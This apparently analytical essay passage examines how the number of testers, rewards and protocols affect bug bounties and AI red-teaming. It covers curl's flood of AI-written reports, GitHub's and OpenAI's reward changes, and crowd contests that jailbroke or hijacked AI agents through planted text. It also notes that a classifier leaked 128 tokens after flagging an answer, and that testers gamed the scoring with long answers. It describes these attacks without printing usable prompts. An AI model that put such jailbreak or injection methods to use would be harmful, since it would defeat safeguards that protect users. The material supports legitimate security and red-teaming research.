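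curl received more reports than before, and they were better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that the team confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. That share matched or exceeded the 2024 level, before the flood of AI-written reports. More of the remaining reports described genuine bugs that posed no security risk. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*, Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

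AI tools were improving around the time the bounty ended, and Stenberg says almost every report now uses them. People who would once have submitted nonsense may have had better software, so removing the money did not necessarily drive them away and leave the serious researchers. The two changes of platform also make it hard to tell how ending the bounty affected the number of reports.

In an informal poll by Stenberg, people working on more than two dozen projects reported similar trends, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, where maintainers were complaining about duplicates. Mozilla pays for security bugs in Firefox, so AI-assisted reports seem to have improved with or without a bounty. AI tools are therefore a more likely explanation for curl's improvement than the loss of rewards, although the poll didn't measure the share of reports that were confirmed.

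curl's experience does show that a widely used project can receive many valid reports without paying for them. Some reporters have employers who pay them instead. In September, for example, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw that curl had rated as high severity since 2023. An AI developer might also get free reports from researchers with their own reasons to examine its models, but it would have little control over which parts they tested.

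To isolate the effect of pay, a project would have to keep the platform and entry rules fixed and offer money only for some components, chosen at random. It could then compare the number and severity of confirmed flaws in the paid and unpaid components.

### When nobody has time to read the reports

Better reports didn't solve curl's workload problem. Stenberg (2026) says in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each report takes hours to days to assess and that higher-quality reports take longer. If 15.5% of reports describe real vulnerabilities and each report takes four hours to assess, the team spends about 26 hours per confirmed vulnerability.

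An organiser that can't keep up with its reports gains very little from hiring more testers. Suppose its staff can check 50 reports a month and 15% are valid, so they confirm seven or eight flaws. If twice as many testers send 100 reports of the same quality, the staff will still confirm seven or eight, and the backlog will grow by 50 reports a month. Entry rules or better instructions that doubled the valid share to 30% would double the number of confirmed flaws without adding anyone. Hiring another person to check reports could have the same effect.

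AI has made this imbalance much worse by making reports so cheap to generate. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

Careful selection before submission doesn't remove the problem either. Stenberg (2026) describes a batch of 45 findings from an AI scanner, of which curl confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the issue backwards. The ordinary bugs were useful, but the team had to assess each one for security before treating it as routine.

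The maintainers eventually stopped handling vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it gave the team time to rest and return to other work. The break didn't reduce the number of undiscovered flaws, and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. From 26 October, the project asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. An AI developer could do the same for minor failures, but probably not for a jailbreak that anyone could copy and use.

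GitHub (2026) responded to a growing queue by treating researchers differently according to their record, announcing two sets of rewards effective from 27 July.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Researchers qualify for the VIP tier's higher rewards with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can initially submit up to four reports to the public programme.

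The split should help GitHub's staff spend their time on people who are usually right. It also pays a newcomer a quarter of what an established researcher would earn for the same serious flaw. If Wang and colleagues are right that occasional reporters care little about the amount, GitHub may lose few of their reports. But a professional who is new to GitHub would start at the lower rate and may prefer to work elsewhere. GitHub's announcement has no data on how the change affected findings, so it isn't yet clear whether the staff time saved is worth the loss of outsiders.

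An AI developer can also make reports quicker to check. Stenberg asks for a short explanation written by a person, a program that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a fix. For models, the equivalent could be the exact conversation, the model version and the results of repeated attempts. OpenAI's automatic scoring in *IH-Challenge* went further, because its staff didn't have to judge any successes by hand. Automatic scoring works for a leaked PIN, but it would be much less reliable for subtle medical advice or political bias.

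### Larger rewards for better reports

While GitHub cut its public rewards, OpenAI raised its own. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. An exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000.

OpenAI raised its maximum payment before bonuses from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025 and has kept it there, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. It multiplies the payment for a high-quality report and gives larger bonuses to testers at higher levels of its five-level loyalty scheme. It also plans temporary bonus pools for people who test newly launched features, which should attract testers to code that few have examined.

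These changes resemble GitHub's more than the headline figures suggest. Both companies now pay more to people with a good record, and both want fewer reports that waste their engineers' time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts this pattern, arguing that as AI makes possible flaws easier to find, unverified reports will lose value, while verified reports that help engineers fix flaws will be worth more. OpenAI may be better able to handle extra reports because its engineers use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes.

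The large rewards are for conventional security flaws. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as a model performing harmful actions at scale, pays up to $7,500, as Tom Quinn reported on the news site DIGIT. A professional who could find either kind would therefore have a strong financial reason to look for security flaws. If OpenAI wanted more of these people to test how its models behave, raising the safety rewards might help more than advertising the programme more widely.

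## What crowds and automated attackers have found in AI models

Organisers of large AI red-teaming exercises usually publish how many people took part and how often they succeeded. These counts are the most direct evidence of how the number of testers affects what AI testing finds. But each exercise had only one crowd, so researchers can only infer what a smaller crowd would have missed.

Testers contributed unevenly in early exercises. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The public event at DEF CON in 2023 spread the work across more than 2,200 people, who held about 17,000 conversations with eight models, or roughly eight conversations per person. They took short turns, so none of them had long to search.

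### Almost 2,000 people against 22 models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated settings, competing for $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded, or one in 29. (The published average success rate is 12.7%, apparently because it divides successes by sessions instead of attempts.)

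Every model failed repeatedly in every setting, so a much smaller crowd would probably have got nearly the same result. Afterwards, Zou and colleagues selected up to five good attacks for each of the 968 combinations of model and setting. They ended up with 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination had failed at least five times, even after a stricter judge had removed the weaker attacks.

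The total of 62,000 is a poor measure of how many distinct flaws the crowd found. Prizes depended partly on the number of successes, so anyone with a reusable attack had a reason to try it everywhere. One attack, with hardly any changes, worked on one Google model in 58% of the settings. The organisers had specified all 44 goals in advance. Another 2,000 people could have found new ways to reach those goals, but the contest would have given them no reason to look for kinds of harm the organisers hadn't thought of.

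The totals don't show whether people who joined late added anything, but they suggest that practice helped. OpenAI's o3 entered the contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because its testers had already spent weeks learning what worked.

### Fifty people did most of the work

A later Gray Swan contest shows more clearly who in a crowd finds what. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a $40,000 prize fund by spending three weeks trying to hijack AI agents with planted text. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

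The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged two or three, for a total of roughly 1,040. Contests are more likely than bug bounties to produce this concentration because entrants can score repeatedly with one good idea, whereas a bounty usually pays for each bug once.

The two shares are equal, so if the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. They had more successes because they made around 4,800 attempts each, while the others made about 80. They may still have been more skilled, for example if they chose harder models. But for an organiser who only wanted more successes, the 414 casual entrants together were about as useful as seven of those 50.

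An organiser looking for new flaws should care more about who had the original ideas. Dziemian and colleagues searched a sample of the successful attacks for families of near-identical ones that worked in at least three settings, and found five. The most widely applicable family worked in 21 settings and on nine models, and every attack in it came from one person. Three other families each came from a single person, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

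A random half of the crowd would have had a 50% chance of missing the person behind the most widely applicable family, and only about a 6% chance of including all four of these people. These odds may exaggerate the loss, because the sample contained less than a third of the successes and other entrants may have had the same ideas. It is also unclear whether the four were among the 50 most active people. If they were, the organiser could have left out the casual entrants and lost little; otherwise, some of the best ideas came from people who barely took part.

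On every model, the number of successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. This could mean the crowd was far from running out of new attacks, but it could equally mean that people were reusing attacks they already had. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so rewording one attack 500 times would produce the same straight line. A few curves became steeper partway through, which they attribute to people discovering an effective attack and then applying it widely.

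A smaller crowd would have affected the results most for the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus failed in only about 60 of 12,000 attempts, in 13 of the 37 settings used for the results, so losing one or two productive people could have made it look considerably safer than it was. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 1,700 times and in all 37 settings, so half as many people would surely have exposed most of its problems. Opus's failures also revealed more about other models' weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 of the attacks that had beaten Opus and tried them on the other models, and between 44% and 81% worked on each. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus.

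### Thousands of hours for one serious finding

Anthropic has run several tests in which the important result was whether anyone succeeded at all. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000 per report.

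About 183 people actively took part over what Anthropic calls a two-month experimental period. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The testers submitted 113 reports, but no tester got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

One report seemed to succeed completely, but it had exposed a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. After they flagged an answer, the system could still release up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). A single tester made this valuable discovery. A smaller group of testers might have missed it, although anyone who tested long enough might also have found an error of this kind.

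Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful reports had mainly exploited the scoring, for example with long answers that earned points through sheer volume. Recruiting another hundred people under the same rules would probably have produced more such reports, while changing the scoring would have redirected the existing participants.

A public challenge with eight levels followed in February 2025, and 339 active participants made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody passed every level for five days, but four people eventually did, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A random half of the participants would still have had about a 94% chance of including someone who passed every level, but only a 50% chance of including the person who found the universal jailbreak.

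This is good evidence that a large open crowd can include the one person able to succeed. But the size of the crowd may not be why 339 people succeeded where 183 had failed. The tasks were different, and the paid test used an unusually strict system that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

### Four versions of one safeguard

A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), reports tests of four versions of the safeguards. Testers had eight target questions, and an attack counted as a serious finding if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

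| Version | Attempts | Serious findings | Attempts per finding | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage design | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

(For the two-stage design, the paper describes the standard for the last column slightly differently.)

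The final design had the lowest rate of serious findings but also the fewest attempts. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The lack of any attack that answered all eight questions is even weaker evidence of improvement, because there would have been about a 32% chance of that result even if the final design had been no better than the earlier one in this respect. A bigger test would have given Anthropic a firmer answer about its progress, even if it found nothing new.

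The two-stage design provides the best evidence in the opposite direction. The bounty's testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some. These few experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. Their skill, tools or time could explain their success, so an organiser can't tell from this case whether to hire such people or give its current testers better tools.

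Anthropic also changed its protocol for the last two versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted rewards towards attacks that answered more questions, and gave testers sample questions with scoring guides. Cunningham and colleagues say the samples improved the quality of submissions but don't say by how much. Since the safeguards changed as well, the table can't show what the new protocol achieved.

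### People compared with automated attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences using several kinds of automated attacker and a human contest. The contest had a $20,000 prize fund and more than 500 participants, who between them beat all 40 challenges. For 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare the contestants with a program that used a language model to search for successful attacks.

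| Attacker | Scenarios beaten, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the program did better than two of them. It was therefore a fairly good tester, but it could not replace the crowd.

The difference between 75% and 100% is about seven scenarios, which an organiser who had hired only the one strong tester would have wrongly recorded as secure. This gap is the closest thing in these exercises to a measure of what a crowd adds to such a tester. But the crowd also made many more attempts, so its extra successes may have come from more work as well as from different ideas.

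Some of the contestants' successes must have been extremely rare. The published success rate is 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. If somebody beat all of these combinations, as Nasr and colleagues report for the scenarios they compared, fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked against each. A small group would probably have missed those successes.

The comparison is unfair to the program because it made only one run at each scenario, with at most 800 queries, whereas the contestants counted as successful if *any* of them won within a given number of queries. Up to several hundred people may have tried each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the program considerably, because its results varied a lot between runs. The program also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken. The 69% is therefore a poor guide to what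 automated attackers can do now.

People and programs also tend to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which programs with access to a model's internals found effective inputs that people often missed because they looked so unnatural. People found other attacks that automated testing did not, and these worked on many models. An organiser using only people or only programs would probably miss attacks that the other could find.

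The price difference between contests and automated attacks is smaller than one might expect. Zou and colleagues' contest cost about 10 cents in prizes per attempt, and Dziemian and colleagues' cost about 15 cents. Entrants donated much of their labour. Rerunning attacks automatically cost Zou and colleagues around $1,000. If that covered running all 4,700 selected attacks on each of the 19 models they tested, each run cost about one cent. However, repeating a known attack is much easier than inventing one, and the contest figures leave out the cost of running the event and the models.

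### More attempts or a stronger attacker

An organiser can improve an automated attack by letting the program make more attempts, which is like adding testers with the same abilities. The organiser can also replace the program with a more capable one, which is like using a better tester with a higher detection probability.

Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Hughes and colleagues in which the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute the power law to differences in the requests' difficulty, much as Brady and colleagues did for software bugs. An invented example with three requests shows the effect.

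| Attempts at each request | 10% chance per attempt | 1% chance | 0.1% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Going from ten attempts to 100 adds 33 percentage points, as would adding about 100 more people working independently. Gaining the next 30 points takes 900 more attempts, which would be expensive to pay people to make but may be trivial for a program.

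Zou and colleagues saw failures rise much faster when they reused attacks that had already worked. Models failed in 20% to 60% of settings with one attempt per setting, and most models failed in nearly all settings with ten. Someone could exploit the contest's findings this quickly, but a program starting from nothing would need longer.

Extra attempts by one program are also less independent than the table assumes. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. In a larger set of scenarios, it beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, typically within 13 queries. It beat an undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of them, typically taking 58 queries when it succeeded. Hundreds more queries didn't help in the other 25%. Restarting the program or using a different one would probably have been a better use of the money.

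To measure the effect of a stronger attacker, Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from open models so that they would agree to attack others. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, allowing up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Their measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. (The paper gives the correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another.)

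For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. If $p$ is the success rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, on a suitably transformed scale, the fitted relation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\delta,$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ from target to target. This gives an S-shaped curve. As an invented example, suppose an equally capable attacker succeeds 50% of the time, and each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds by ten.

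| Capability gap | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Improving a weak attacker by one unit, from −2 to −1, makes it about nine times as successful. The same improvement to an attacker already at 1 adds only eight percentage points to its success rate. An organiser whose attacker rarely succeeds therefore has much to gain from a stronger one, while an organiser whose attacker usually succeeds should look for harder targets or different kinds of flaw. But if every tester switches to the same strong model, they may all start finding the same flaws.

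Capability explains only part of a target's resistance to attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. The relation was weaker in the human contests. Among Dziemian and colleagues' 13 models, the correlation between capability and failure rate was −0.31, which is not statistically significant for so few models. Zou and colleagues also found only a limited correlation.

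Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will become less effective because models will improve while human capability stays fixed. They represented a human tester by a score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. That is a questionable measure of how well someone can manipulate a model, though they found that scores in social science subjects predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. Human capability also isn't fixed if testers use AI, as some of Sharma and colleagues' participants did.

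### When successes become rare

Leading models are now harder to break than they were two years ago. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that when the company launched its public testing site, the Arena, in September 2024, skilled testers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

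Cunningham and colleagues report that the one serious attack on their final design took its finder 30 hours. That figure understates the effort involved because it leaves out everyone who searched and failed. All the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. For the earlier design, the four attacks that answered every question took their finders an average of 27 hours. The improvement therefore showed up mainly in how few people succeeded. Successful testers needed about as long as before, but the number of attempts per serious finding almost quadrupled.

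If testers make serious findings at a steady average of one per 1,736 hours, an organiser would need about 5,200 hours of testing for a 95% chance of at least one. A protocol that doubled the rate would save 2,600 of those hours. Because this average is based on only one finding, the true average could be anywhere between about 310 and 69,000 hours. The safeguards protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a leading model, so testing current systems may take more or less time.

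When successes are rarer, a small team gains less from spending money on either more testers or better protocols. Ten testers who each have a 1% chance of success will probably find nothing, even if the organiser doubles their number or their individual chances.

For an organiser determined to find the flaw, though, a better protocol becomes more valuable as successes become rarer. The next table shows how many independent testers are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

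| Each tester's chance | Testers needed | Needed if the protocol doubles that chance | Testers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 149 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497 | 1,498 |

A tool that costs as much as 50 testers is well worth buying in the second row but not in the first. Nobody can be sure a tool will double a chance they have barely been able to measure, though a trial with planted flaws would help.

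Hiring thousands of people may not be possible anyway. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to test frontier models now that many of the models are agents, because setting up attacks takes more technical skill. The Arena's community had grown to about 15,000 people on the chat service Discord, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep members interested. He has a commercial reason to stress how hard good testers are to find, but the barrier he describes is plausible.

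The most successful tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, so recruiting only people with obvious credentials can be a mistake. Gray Swan is investing in both recruitment and testers' ability with its redesigned Arena, launched on 20 October 2026, which offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid work.

Gray Swan is also offering more money. After repeating its planted-text contest five times between January and August 2026, it opened the new Arena with a version that had $300,000 in prizes. Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, describes this version in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) as a three-week public bounty and the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

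The two earlier Gray Swan contests each offered about $86 in prizes per participant, although the first was more than four times as large. At that rate, $300,000 would attract about 3,500 people. If Fredrikson is right about the shortage of capable testers, the money may go to fewer people who each work longer. Gray Swan could make the results far more useful by publishing, for each distinct family of attacks, who found it first, when that person joined and how many hours they had worked. Those records would show whether newcomers and occasional testers had found anything the regulars missed.
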